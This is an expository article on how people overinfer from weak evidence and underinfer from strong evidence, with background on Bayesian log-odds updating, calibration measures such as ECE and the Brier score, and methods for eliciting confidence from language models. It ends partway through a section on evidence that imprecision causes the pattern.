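# Overinference from weak evidence and underinference from strong evidence, in people and in the stated confidence of AI systems

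## Evidence strength, belief updating and stated confidence

Belief updating is the revision of a probability after new evidence arrives. Bayes' rule gives the size of the correct revision, and psychologists and economists have long compared people's revisions with it. One standard task uses two decks of cards. The green deck has more spades than diamonds, and the purple deck has more diamonds. A computer picks one of the decks with equal probability and shows a card from it, a spade, without revealing the deck's colour. A person then says how likely it is that the deck is green. A language model can read the same description and give its own percentage.

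Both answers should rise above 50%, because spades are more common in the green deck. How far they should rise depends on what the decks contain. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) gave people this task with decks of 337 or 1,665 cards, sizes that make it easy to see which way the evidence points but hard to work out exactly how strong it is. They argue in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people in this position revise too much on weak evidence and too little on strong evidence.

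### Bayes' rule in log-odds

If a claim has probability p, its odds are p/(1−p). To get the correct odds after the card (the posterior), Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before it (the prior) by a likelihood ratio: the chance of drawing a spade from the green deck divided by the chance of drawing one from the purple deck. Logarithms turn that multiplication into addition. On the scale of log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), Augenblick and colleagues write the rule as

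log-odds of the posterior = log-odds of the prior ± S

S = | ln( P(signal if green) / P(signal if purple) ) |

A signal is evidence about which of several possibilities is true, and S is its strength. A spade adds S to the log-odds of green, and a diamond subtracts S.

Suppose an observer draws a card from one of two decks, green or purple, with a 50% prior on each. The green deck has 177 spades and 160 diamonds, and the purple deck has the reverse. If the card is a spade, the likelihood ratio in favor of green is 177/160, or about 1.11, and its logarithm is about 0.1. A prior of 50% has log-odds of zero, so the posterior log-odds are 0.1, and the probability of green rises only to 1/(1 + e^−0.1), or 52.5%. Now suppose the green deck has 321 spades and 16 diamonds, and the purple deck again has the reverse. The likelihood ratio for a spade is about 20, its logarithm is about 3, and the probability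 of green rises to 1/(1 + e^−3), or 95.3%. A diamond would instead lower the probability of green from 50% to 4.7%.

In a symmetric task like this one, signal precision is the chance that the card points to the true deck. With a 50% prior, precision equals the correct posterior, so the two cards have precisions of 52.5% and 95.3%. With other priors, precision and the correct posterior differ, and percentage points become a poor measure of how much someone has learned. From a prior of 90%, the strong card raises the correct posterior only to 99.4%, a rise of about 9 points instead of 45, although S is 3 in both cases.

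Log-odds also give a way to score wrong answers. Suppose an observer answers 55% after the weak card. The log-odds of 55% are 0.2, so the observer has treated a signal of strength 0.1 as if its strength were 0.2. The weight on the signal is the implied strength divided by the actual strength, which here is 2. An observer who answers 90% after the strong card has moved by 2.2 when the correct move was 3, so the weight is 0.73. A weight above 1 is overinference and a weight below 1 is underinference. Since both decks start out equally likely, neither error can come from mishandling the prior.

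### Measures of calibration

Unlike ordinary questions, the card task has a correct probability for every response. If a model answers "Canberra" with 87% confidence, researchers can check whether the answer is right, but they can't calculate whether 87% was the proper figure. They therefore score confidence over many answers at once.

Confidence is calibrated when it matches the share of answers that are right, so that about 80% of answers given at 80% confidence are right. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, write this condition as P(correct | confidence = q) = q for every q. Three measures of error in confidence recur in the literature. In their formulas, pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, yᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and n is the number of answers.

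**Signed overconfidence** is mean confidence minus accuracy:

(1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)

A positive value means overconfidence, and a negative value means underconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition from psychology.

**Expected calibration error** (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across them:

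Σ over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × | accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin |

Expected calibration error (ECE) uses absolute values, so it measures the size of the miscalibration but not whether confidence is too high or too low. ECE also changes with the choice of bins.

**The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

(1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

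Lower scores are better. The score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually holds. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that guessing randomly on four-option questions and stating 25% confidence in each guess scores 0.1875.

A hypothetical example shows how these measures can differ. A model gets 95 of 100 easy questions right and 65 of 100 hard ones, and states 80% confidence in every answer. Its mean confidence and overall accuracy are both 80%, so signed overconfidence is zero, and because all the answers fall in one bin, ECE is zero too. Yet the model is 15 points underconfident on the easy questions and 15 points overconfident on the hard ones. Its Brier score is 0.16. If it had stated 95% confidence on the easy questions and 65% on the hard ones, signed overconfidence and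 ECE would still be zero, but the Brier score would fall to 0.1375.

The improvement comes from what forecasters call resolution, the ability to separate answers that are likely to be right from those that are not. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) uses a standard decomposition of the Brier score into calibration error, resolution and the inherent unpredictability of the task. Judging whether confidence responds correctly to evidence requires both calibration error and resolution, or separate results for easy and hard questions.

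### How researchers obtain a model's confidence

The most direct way to measure a model's confidence is to prompt it for an answer and a probability. The probability it writes is its stated confidence. ConfidenceBench asks for a letter from A to D and a number from 0 to 100, and explains that 100 means certain and 25 is the level of a random guess. Michael and colleagues instead request a probability for every option and rescale the probabilities if they don't add up to one. Asking for a probability works on any model, including commercial ones whose internals outsiders can't inspect. However, Wang and Zhang observe that the number may reflect a learned style of communication more than any underlying estimate.

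Token probabilities are a second way to measure a model's confidence. A language model generates text in short units called tokens, and computes a probability for every candidate token before it produces one. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) takes the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the position where the answer should appear and rescales them to sum to one. For free-text answers of several tokens, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities, so that long answers don't score low just for being long. They also stress that this score depends on the text before the answer, so the same answer can score differently after different text. Many commercial providers do not release token probabilities.

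Researchers can also ask a model the same question many times, with some randomness in the generation, and count how often the answers agree. For free text, they first group answers that mean the same thing. Semantic entropy measures how spread out the answers are across those groups.

The remaining method uses the model's activations, which are the numbers its layers compute while processing a text. Researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict something from these activations. The choice of target matters a good deal. Ghosh and colleagues trained their probes to predict whether ten sampled answers would disagree with one another, rather than whether the answer was correct.

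The card task shows why one of these readings should not be substituted for another without checking. Suppose a model is asked only which deck is more likely. The right reply is "green" after both the weak spade and the strong one. A flawless reasoner would give that reply every time, with a token probability near 1 and full agreement across samples, although its belief would be 52.5% in the first case and 95.3% in the second. Token probabilities can still help if the model is asked for a number. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate a model's belief by averaging the integers from 0 to 100, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. But when a model writes "80%", one can trust either the 80 or the probability with which the model generated it, and the two may differ, as Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) point out in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*.

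### Three meanings of "evidence level"

The card task measures evidence by the strength, S, of a supplied signal. The experimenter builds the decks, so S is known exactly and the correct posterior can be calculated from it.

"More evidence" can also mean more observations. Li, Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose chance of heads is unknown, with every value equally likely at the outset. After k heads in n tosses, the correct probability of heads on the next toss is (k + 1)/(n + 2). One head in two tosses gives 50%, and so do twenty heads in forty. If the next toss lands heads, the estimate based on two tosses rises to 60%, while the one based on forty rises to only 51.2%. A stated 50% therefore doesn't show how much evidence it is based on, and the difference appears only when the estimate is updated on new evidence.

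Signal strength and the number of observations can vary separately. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, describes a task that he designed with his fellow psychologist Dale Griffin, in which a coin lands on one side three times in five, but the observer does not know which side. With h heads and t tails, the strength of the whole sample is

S = | h − t | × ln(0.6/0.4)

Three heads in three spins give an S of 1.2 and a correct posterior of 77%. Ten heads in seventeen spins give the same values, because heads again outnumber tails by three. Griffin and Tversky call the lopsidedness of the sample its "strength" and the number of spins its "weight". Both words have different meanings above, where strength, S, also depends on the number of spins and how far apart the rival hypotheses are, and the weight on a signal describes the observer's response to it.

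Finally, the level of evidence might mean how easy a question is. A model that answers a trivia question from its own knowledge receives no signal, and its only evidence is what it retained from training. Researchers usually measure the question's difficulty by the share of answers that are correct. Michael and colleagues' LifeEval test sets the difficulty in advance. It gives a model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, asks it to guess the age of death, and asks how likely the guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the real probability. A narrower margin makes the question harder without changing the subject. But the model receives no new signal between one belief and another, so there is no S against which to compare a revision.

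The human finding concerns the strength of supplied signals, while most calibration tests of AI concern question difficulty. Li, Shung and Stadie note that most calibration work holds the evidence fixed for each question. Such work can establish whether confidence matches accuracy, but it leaves open whether confidence would change correctly if the evidence changed. They treat that as a separate requirement, evidence sensitivity. For the same question with two different bodies of evidence, s and t, it demands

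confidence(t) − confidence(s) ≈ P(correct | t) − P(correct | s)

One of their tests gives a model a patient's history alone, then the history with different combinations of physical examination, imaging and laboratory results. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) comes closer still to the card task, because it records how far evidence moves a model's forecast in log-odds, the scale on which S is defined. But a large movement could be a sound response to good evidence or an overreaction to poor evidence, and telling them apart requires an independent value for the strength of the evidence.

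The hard-easy effect (overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones) resembles overinference from weak signals and underinference from strong ones, and the two may be linked. Tversky (1992), in *Decision Under Conflict*, proposed that people judge by the balance of arguments for and against an answer and give too little weight to how much evidence there is, and that this could explain why overconfidence varies with difficulty. But difficulty may not be a good stand-in for signal strength. In the card task the direction of the evidence is clear and only its strength is uncertain, whereas on a hard question a model may settle on the wrong answer. And a model that never stated a confidence below 60% or above 90% would be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, however well it had weighed the evidence.

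People's judgments give weak signals too much weight and strong signals too little. Tests are needed to show whether the stated confidence of language models does the same, using signals of known strength and some check on how the model turns an estimate into a number. If it does, a further question is whether an imprecise sense of evidence strength is the cause.

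## How an imprecise sense of evidence strength produces both errors

Suppose an observer sees a spade and knows that spades favor the green deck, but has no idea how strongly. Some signals are weak and others are strong, so a reasonable observer would raise the probability of green by the same moderate amount every time. That is too much after the weak card described above, which warrants a probability of 52.5%, and too little after the strong one, which warrants 95.3%. Augenblick and colleagues start their explanation from this extreme case. People usually have a rough idea of how strong the evidence is, which makes both errors smaller but doesn't remove them.

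### A known direction and a noisy estimate

In the theory, a signal has a direction and a strength, S. The observer perceives the direction correctly but has only an estimate, e, of the strength. The observer may form this estimate deliberately or automatically, perhaps through hurried mental arithmetic, a simplified picture of the decks, or attention to only part of the information.

Augenblick and colleagues assume that the estimate is right on average, so that E[e | S] = S, and that no estimate reveals the strength with certainty. They also assume that higher estimates go with stronger signals. More exactly, for any two strengths, the chance of an estimate e under the stronger signal, divided by its chance under the weaker one, rises with e (the monotone likelihood ratio property).

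The observer also has an expected strength for signals of this kind, S₀, before forming any estimate. S₀ may be wrong, but it has to lie somewhere between the weakest and the strongest possible signal. The observer then combines the two:

perceived strength = α × e + (1 − α) × S₀, with α between 0 and 1

Here α is the observer's trust in the estimate. It can differ from one estimate to the next, and the observer need not set it by Bayes' rule. The theory requires only that α stay below 1, because someone who knows that an estimate is noisy gives it less than full weight.

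### Why the error changes sign once

The simplest case has the same α for every estimate. Since the estimates average out to S, the average error is

average perceived strength − S = (1 − α) × (S₀ − S)

On average, an observer overestimates signals weaker than S₀ and underestimates stronger ones. With S₀ = 1 and α = 0.6, the observer perceives a signal of strength 0.1 as 0.46 on average, which corresponds to an answer of 61%, and a signal of strength 3 as 2.2, which corresponds to an answer of 90%.

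In Proposition 1, Augenblick and colleagues cover the general case, in which α can vary. They state that there is a single switching point, S*, and that the observer overinfers on average from every signal weaker than S* and underinfers from every stronger one. Their proof uses the distance the observer moves away from each estimate, which is (1 − α) × (S₀ − e). This quantity is positive for estimates below S₀ and negative for those above it, so it changes sign once. A stronger signal makes high estimates more likely relative to low ones, and a theorem of Samuel Karlin then implies that the average of this quantity can also change sign only once as S rises. To show that the change happens within the range of possible strengths, they argue that the average perceived strength must be above S for the weakest signal and below S for the strongest.

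That last step holds when α is constant, but it can fail when α varies a lot. For example, suppose true strengths run from 1 to 9, S₀ is 2, and the estimate is 10 with probability S/10 and 0 otherwise. An observer who accepts an estimate of 0 almost completely, and lowers an estimate of 10 to just above 2, meets all the assumptions. Yet this observer perceives a signal of strength 1 as about 0.2 on average, and underinfers from every stronger signal too. The general result therefore needs a further condition that excludes observers who trust low estimates far more than high ones. The version that Augenblick and colleagues fit to their data doesn't have this problem.

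### The log-normal case

For that version they assume that the logarithm of S follows a normal distribution with variance σ_S², and that the logarithm of the estimate scatters around the truth with variance σ_e². The observer applies Bayes' rule to the estimate. On the logarithmic scale, the result is a weighted average of expected strength and estimated strength (with small corrections for the variances), and the share given to the estimate is

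β = σ_S² / (σ_S² + σ_e²)

Precise estimates bring β close to 1, and noisy ones bring it close to 0. Averaging over all the estimates an observer might form gives

average perceived strength = k × S^β

k = exp(β²σ_e²/2) × S₀^(1−β)

Dividing by S gives the weight on the signal, k × S^−(1−β), which equals 1 at the switching point S* = k^(1/(1−β)). Psychophysics, the study of how people perceive physical quantities such as brightness and heaviness, has long used power functions of this kind. In a March 2023 version of their paper, Augenblick and colleagues present their theory as extending that work to the strength of information.

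Their first card experiment gave k = 0.88 and β = 0.76. Those values produce the following answers from a 50% prior:

| Signal strength S | Correct answer | Perceived strength | Answer given | Weight on the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50.5% | 0.045 | 51.1% | 2.25 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.15 | 53.8% | 1.53 |
| 0.58 | 64.1% | 0.58 | 64.1% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.88 | 70.7% | 0.88 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 2.03 | 88.4% | 0.68 |

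The switch comes near S = 0.58, a precision of 0.64. In percentage points the overinference looks trivial, at just over one point for the weak card, while the underinference from the strong card is about seven. Only the weight shows that the observer has treated the weak card as half again as strong as it is. (The answers in the table come from converting average perceived strength into a probability. The average of many people's percentages would differ slightly, because the conversion is a curve.)

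If the theory is right, a β of 0.76 means that the noise in people's estimates has about a third of the variance of the strengths. More noise lowers β and makes the weight depend more steeply on S. Augenblick and colleagues also give an example in which the noise comes from limited attention. A signal's log strength is the average of n components, and a person takes in only some of them. β is the share they take in, so someone who uses three out of four has a β of 0.75.

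In the attention example, people who look at the same components make the same mistakes, so a whole group can overrate one strong signal and underrate another that is just as strong. The predicted pattern therefore appears only when a test averages over many signals of equal strength. Repeated answers from one language model probably share their errors in the same way, so asking about one pair of decks a thousand times wouldn't solve the problem.

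The theory predicts the location of the switching point much less firmly than its existence. S* depends on the expected strength, S₀, and Augenblick and colleagues explain only loosely where people get that expectation. A person or a language model that has mostly seen strong evidence could switch well above a precision of 0.64 without contradicting the theory. A weight that stayed on one side of 1 across a very wide range of strengths would be a much more serious problem for it.

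### When the conditions fail

The theory applies when people pay attention to the signal, know which conclusion it favors, form a reasonable estimate of its strength, and are at least partly aware that the estimate is imperfect. Augenblick and colleagues think these conditions are common but not universal, and the prediction changes if any of them fails.

People sometimes ignore very weak information, so they underinfer from it in cases where the theory would otherwise predict the most overinference.

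Uncertainty about a signal's direction generally produces underinference from weak and strong signals alike. An observer who can't tell whether a signal favors green or purple has to estimate a strength that could be positive or negative, and the natural expected value is zero. Pulling the estimate toward zero moves it toward no revision. Some observers will also get the direction wrong. If the true value is +2 and someone perceives −1, the mistake is hard to classify as either overinference or underinference.

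Systematically biased estimates can move the switching point or eliminate it. For example, if estimates average twice the true strength, S, and α is a constant 0.6, average perceived strength is 1.2 × S + 0.4 × S₀, which exceeds S at every strength.

An observer who is unaware of the noise sets α to 1 and takes each estimate at face value. The individual answers are then more scattered, but the average weight is 1, so neither error appears on average. The bias comes from correcting for the noise, so a language model with noisy internal estimates would show it only if the model also pulled those estimates toward some value.

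### Conservatism and shrinkage toward 50%

Long before this theory, psychologists described belief updating more simply, saying that people are conservative and revise their beliefs too little. *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) reviewed the experiments, and Augenblick and colleagues quote its conclusion that underinference is "by far the dominant direction of bias". They add that none of the reviewed studies that showed people a single symmetric binary signal used a precision below 0.6. A recent version of conservatism comes from Aydogan, Baillon and colleagues (2025), whose subjects behaved as if they had missed 28% of the signals. Nothing in this account would raise the weight above 1, and the average weight is 0.72 at every strength if people miss strong signals as often as weak ones.

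Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, offer an explanation much closer to that of Augenblick and colleagues. They define cognitive uncertainty as a person's doubt about whether their own answer is the best one available given the information. A person works out a noisy version of the right answer and mixes it with a default, the answer they would give without thinking. On average,

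answer = λ × correct answer + (1 − λ) × default

where λ falls as the noise increases. Augenblick and colleagues describe this as shading toward the prior. Enke and Graeber themselves only require the default to be intermediate, and report that beliefs compress toward 50:50. An earlier version of their paper, Enke and Graeber (2019), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, attributes the default to an "ignorance prior", which treats all the possibilities as equally likely. In the card task with equally likely decks, the prior and the ignorance prior are both 50%.

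With λ = 0.8, the answer is 52.0% after the weak card (a weight of 0.80) and 86.2% after the strong card (a weight of 0.61). Both theories predict that the weight falls as signals get stronger, so a falling weight is not evidence for one over the other. They differ only for weak signals, where shrinkage toward 50% still predicts underinference. Enke and Graeber's belief-updating tasks used precisions of 65%, 75% and 90%, all above the switching point that Augenblick and colleagues later estimated, so those tasks could not have revealed overinference from a single weak signal.

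The comparison is harder to interpret when the prior is not 50%. Suppose the prior is 10% and a signal should raise it to 20%. Someone who compresses toward 50% with λ = 0.8 answers 26%, and the implied weight is 1.4, although they have no tendency to overrate signals. Augenblick and colleagues show in their appendix that neglecting the prior distorts the measure in a similar way. Gonzalez-Fernandez (2024) gives a more general reason for caution in *Belief Bias Identification*. In a laboratory experiment, overinference looked less common once the analysis allowed for several other biases at the same time.

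Enke and Graeber also point out that their equation fits a different process, in which a person thinks carefully with probability λ and otherwise picks an answer at random from a distribution centered on the default. The averages would be identical, but the individual answers would show a cluster near the correct value and a scatter of guesses instead of a general shift toward the middle. Researchers who report only mean answers can't tell these processes apart.

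### Attention before noisy processing

Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, put a second error ahead of the noise. One of their examples is an asset that is either good or bad. Its price rises with a 70% chance if it is good and a 30% chance if it is bad. On seeing a rise, people focus on the possibility most representative of it, the good asset, and exaggerate its link to the signal:

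perceived P(signal | state) = P(signal | state) × [P(signal | state) / P(signal)]^θ

A state is one of the possible truths, and θ measures how much attention distorts a person's beliefs about them. When there are two states, the person in effect counts the signal 1 + θ times. Noisy processing then pulls the probabilities toward equal odds, as in Enke and Graeber's equation.

Without the attention step, people would move the same fraction λ of the correct distance in every symmetric problem, and would always underreact. The attention step raises the weight on a very weak signal to about λ × (1 + θ), which can exceed 1. If θ is 0.5 and λ is 0.75, the weight is 1.12 on the weak cards and 0.62 on the strong ones. In the card task, a weight that falls from above 1 to below 1 as the cards get stronger is therefore evidence against conservatism and simple shrinkage, but it doesn't distinguish Augenblick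 and colleagues' model from Ba and colleagues' model.

Adding more possible states leads people to overreact. Suppose the asset might also be one of three intermediate types, with 40%, 50% and 60% chances of a price rise. A rise is now weaker evidence about the asset's quality, because much of the prior probability belongs to the intermediate types. People still focus on the good type, so they overreact. In experiments by Ba and colleagues, most participants overreacted with as few as three states, at every signal precision tested.

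Ba and colleagues also measured how much of the predictable variation in people's answers each theory could explain, on a scale where Bayes' rule scores 0 and a perfect account scores 1. Noise alone scored 1.00 in simple problems and 0.36 in complex ones, while attention and noise together scored 1.00 and 0.92. However, the 0.36 is for a theory in which noise pulls beliefs toward equal odds, not one in which it pulls perceived strength toward S₀. Augenblick and colleagues wrote their theory for two possible states, so it makes no direct prediction about five.

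### Neglect of several features

In the card task, the strength of the evidence depends only on the mix of suits. Most evidence has several features that matter together, such as the size of an effect and the reliability of the source. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026) argues that people perceive each feature as closer to a value they know from experience than it really is, especially when they neglect that feature. Neglecting a single feature produces the same pattern of overinference from weak signals and underinference from strong ones, but neglecting several can break it.

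An example from the slides of an earlier talk, Bastianello and Imas (2025), in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, shows how. An observer sees a firm's monthly profit and judges whether the firm is good or bad. Profits have a persistence, ρ, which is the share of one month's deviation from the average that carries over to the next. The month also brings a fresh shock, ε. When the two types of firm differ in average profit by one standard deviation of the shock, the strength of the signal is

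S = (1 − ρ) × ε + (1 − ρ)²/2

High persistence weakens the signal because most of the month's profit carries over from the month before. In their inference experiment, Bastianello and Imas estimate that participants ignored the actual persistence and behaved as if it were always 0.6. The table uses that figure and rests on the simplifying assumption that people see the shock correctly.

| True persistence | Shock | True S | Perceived S | Weight on the signal |
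|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.16 | 6.4 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.205 | 0.88 | 4.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.585 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 2.205 | 0.88 | 0.40 |

If the shock stays at 2 and persistence changes, the weight crosses 1 as usual, so people overinfer from weak signals and underinfer from strong ones. If persistence stays at 0.9 and the shock changes, people overinfer from both the weaker and the stronger signal, and the gap between perceived and true strength is larger for the stronger one. At a persistence of 0.1, they underinfer from both, more severely from the weaker one. The result of an experiment therefore depends on which feature the experimenter varies. If a test with realistic evidence doesn't find the standard pattern, the reason could be that the observer neglected the wrong feature, not that strength is easy to judge.

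Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, attribute the errors to the observer's uncertainty about what process generated the signal. The observer still follows Bayes' rule. A clue that turns up 60% of the time under one hypothesis and 40% under the other has the same likelihood ratio as one that turns up 6% and 4% of the time, so an observer who fully trusted those figures would update equally on both. An observer without complete trust may respond to them differently. None of the other theories here gives the clue's rarity a separate role, so lowering both likelihoods while keeping their ratio fixed would be a useful test.

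### Response-scale compression

All these theories concern how people reach a belief. An error can also enter afterwards, when someone turns the belief into a number. Response-scale compression pulls reported probabilities toward some point c, whatever the underlying belief:

stated probability = c + λ × (belief − c)

If c is 50%, this has the same form as Enke and Graeber's equation, and the card task alone can't show whether people compressed the probability when judging the evidence or when reporting the result. One check is to ask for a probability that requires no inference, such as the chance of drawing a spade from a deck of 321 spades and 16 diamonds. That chance is 95.3%, the same as the correct posterior after the strong card. Someone who answers 86% to both questions is probably compressing the probability when reporting it.

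Pulling answers toward another number can look like misperceiving the strength of evidence. Suppose someone has correct beliefs but moves every answer a fifth of the way toward 75%. Asked for the probability of green, this person answers 57% after the weak spade, which looks like overinference, and 91% after the strong spade, which looks like underinference. Asked instead for the probability of purple after the weak spade, the same person answers 53%, although the card is evidence against purple, and the answers for green and purple add up to 110%. Someone who misperceives the strength of the card makes the same error in log-odds whichever deck the question names.

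Augenblick and colleagues report that the colors and suits made no difference to their results. They also tested whether people misread probabilities in general, using asymmetric signals, whose likelihoods under the two decks don't mirror each other. If people did, a likelihood near 0.5 should have had a special effect on their answers, but it had no systematic effect.

The reversal test would not rule out a symmetric habit. An observer might say "about 75%" for whichever deck the card favors and "about 25%" for the other, and so overinfer from weak signals and underinfer from strong ones without estimating their strength. This possibility is especially relevant to language models, which may have learned a stock way of expressing confidence. Making the calculation easier, with small decks and round numbers, helps distinguish the two explanations. It should bring the weight closer to 1 if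 noisy estimates are the cause, and make little difference if the cause is a fixed habit.

The table shows what each explanation predicts for a two-way signal with a 50% prior. "Reversed" means asking for the probability of the other hypothesis after the same signal.

| Explanation | Weight on weak signals | Weight on strong signals | Question reversed | Strength harder to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
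| Constant conservatism | Below 1 | Below 1 by the same amount | No change | No change |
| Misperceived strength | Above 1 | Below 1 | No change | Further from 1 in both directions |
| Compression toward 50% | Below 1 | Further below 1 | No change | Lower throughout if the cause is cognitive uncertainty; no change if it is the response scale |
| Pull toward a favorite number, such as 75% | Above 1 when the question names the favored hypothesis | Below 1 | Overinference from weak signals becomes underinference | No change |
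| Symmetric habit ("about 75%" for the favored side) | Above 1 | Below 1 | No change | No change |
| Attention, then noisy processing | Above 1 if λ × (1 + θ) exceeds 1 | Below 1 | No change | Lower throughout, unless attention also narrows |
| Neglect of several features | Above or below 1, depending on the feature that varies | Above or below 1 | No change | Further from 1 when the neglected feature is unusual |

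## Experiments and market data on people

Theories of belief updating differ most on weak signals, which earlier experiments seldom used. Augenblick and colleagues included them in three experiments, then looked in betting and financial markets for the same pattern of overinference from weak signals and underinference from strong ones.

### The card experiment

For Study 1a, Augenblick and colleagues recruited 500 people through the online research platform Prolific in March 2021. Each participant did the two-deck card task twelve times. About two-thirds of the 6,000 answers were about symmetric decks, at sixteen strengths from 0.02 to 3.00. The study randomized which deck had more spades, which suit appeared and whether the decks held 337 or 1,665 cards.

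Every participant earned $3, and five randomly selected participants also won a bonus of $10 or $100. Accurate answers raised the chance of the larger bonus but not its size, so disliking risk gave participants no reason to keep their answers close to 50%.

On average, participants treated stronger cards as stronger evidence, but not by enough. They treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong as they were. The power curve in the previous section was fitted to these answers, and its estimates are fairly precise, with standard errors of 0.02 for k and 0.03 for β. The overinference from weak cards is evidence against both constant conservatism and shrinkage toward 50%.

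Rounding can exaggerate overinference from the weakest cards. At a strength of 0.02 the correct answer is 50.5%, so a person who rounds up to 51% already has a weight of 2. Rounding matters less at a strength of 0.2, where the correct answer is 55.0% and the fitted curve still gives 56.4%. Augenblick and colleagues also included 72 questions in which the two decks had identical contents, so the card provided no evidence. On these, 96% of participants answered exactly 50%, so just seeing a card didn't move them away from 50%.

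### Unequal priors and basketball games

Study 1b, in March 2024, tested whether the pattern holds when the prior isn't 50%. The computer chose one of two, three or four decks, each equally likely. One deck was green, and the others were shades of blue with identical contents. The prior probability of green was therefore 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, while the strength of a card did not depend on the number of decks. Another 500 people answered fifteen questions each.

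With unequal priors, people can make a second mistake, base-rate neglect, which means giving the prior too little weight. To separate the two errors, Augenblick and colleagues fitted this equation at each signal strength:

log-odds of the answer = α × log-odds of the prior ± γ × S

Here α is the weight on the prior and γ is the weight on the signal. (In the previous section, α was trust in an estimate.) Estimates of γ were above 1 for weak signals and below 1 for strong ones. Participants neglected the prior only when the signal was strong. The fitted curve had a β of 0.61, or 0.69 when adjusted for base-rate neglect, so this neglect explained some of the apparent insensitivity to signal strength, but only a minority of it.

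Both card experiments resemble a math exam. Study 2 used basketball instead of cards and recruited 500 American basketball fans in April 2024. For a situation late in each of the four quarters of a hypothetical professional game, the fans saw the score, the time remaining and the leading team's actual chance of winning. They then learned that the team with the ball had either scored two points or missed and lost the ball, and they gave a new estimate of that chance. They did this for four possessions in each quarter.

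The correct answers came from an online calculator that estimates win probabilities from past games. Augenblick and colleagues built simpler calculators as a check and got very similar figures. The strength of the evidence depended mostly on time, since a basket near the end of a game is much better evidence of who will win than the same basket in the first quarter. The score mattered little on the log-odds scale, where a basket that raises a team's chances from 50% to 60% is about as strong as one that raises them from 90% to 93%.

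Fans gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times the correct weight and fourth-quarter events less than two-thirds of the correct weight. They switched from overweighting to underweighting around the third quarter. Nobody had shown them a likelihood or asked them to calculate one, so the pattern doesn't depend on difficult arithmetic with card counts.

| Experiment | k | β | Approximate switching strength |
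|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a, symmetric decks | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.6 |
| Study 1a, asymmetric decks | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Study 1b, unequal priors | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.7 |
| Study 2, basketball | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.2 |

The switching strength for basketball is about a third of that for cards. This is consistent with the theory if fans expect a typical basket to carry little information, but Augenblick and colleagues did not measure what the fans or the card participants expected.

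### Why earlier experiments found mostly underinference

The earliest study of varying signal strength known to Augenblick and colleagues is by the psychologists Phillips and Edwards (1966). The participants in that study saw many sequences of signals and had no financial incentive to be accurate.

The later literature is large but covers a narrow range of signal precisions. The 2019 version of Benjamin's survey drew on 500 experimental treatments from 21 papers about symmetric two-way signals. None of the single-signal studies used a precision below 0.6, so earlier researchers had almost no chance of seeing overinference from one signal. On the curve from Study 1a, the weight is only about 1.09 at 0.6 and drops below 1 after 0.64. Study 1a agrees with the earlier estimates at precisions of two-thirds and above.

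Earlier work hinted that underinference reverses when signals are weak. Benjamin observed that underinference becomes more severe as signals become more diagnostic, and Ba and colleagues credit his survey and a 1968 paper by Edwards with showing that it can turn into overreaction when signals are very noisy. Study 1a tested this directly by giving participants single weak signals and paying them for accuracy.

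Many older experiments also made evidence stronger by showing people more of it, which introduces a different error. In Griffin and Tversky's (1992) coin task, people are more confident after three heads in three spins than after ten in seventeen, although the two samples are equally strong. They focus on the proportion of heads and give too little weight to the number of spins. Griffin and Tversky also found that people respond too little to how far apart the rival hypotheses are, which determines S when there is only one card.

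In Study 1a, participants reacted less to several cards than to one card of the same total strength, which replicated the finding about sample size. The reduction was about the same at every strength, so it lowers the whole curve without changing its slope. An experimenter who builds a strong signal out of many weak ones will therefore find more underinference than one who uses a single strong card.

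Repeated draws can introduce other errors. In the October 2026 version of his paper, Gonzalez-Fernandez reports that the hot-hand fallacy, the belief that a streak is likely to continue, was the most common bias in a laboratory experiment and a major source of mistaken inference. Another advantage of the simpler task is that a single card can't form a streak.

### Evidence that imprecision is the cause

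If noisy estimates produce the pattern, it should be stronger in people whose estimates are noisier. Nobody can observe that noise directly, so Augenblick and colleagues used four substitutes for it. For each, they estimated how much the weight on the signal falls when signal strength, S, rises by one unit. A slope of zero means the weight doesn't depend on strength.

The slope was steeper for participants whose weights varied more across the other questions. It was close to zero for a hypothetical person whose weights never varied.

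**Practice.** The slope was steeper in early rounds. The estimates for Study 1a imply that it went from about −0.53 in the first round to −0.07 in the last, by which point the effect of strength had nearly vanished. In Study 1b the slope was still about −0.7 in the last round, compared with about −1.2 in the first.

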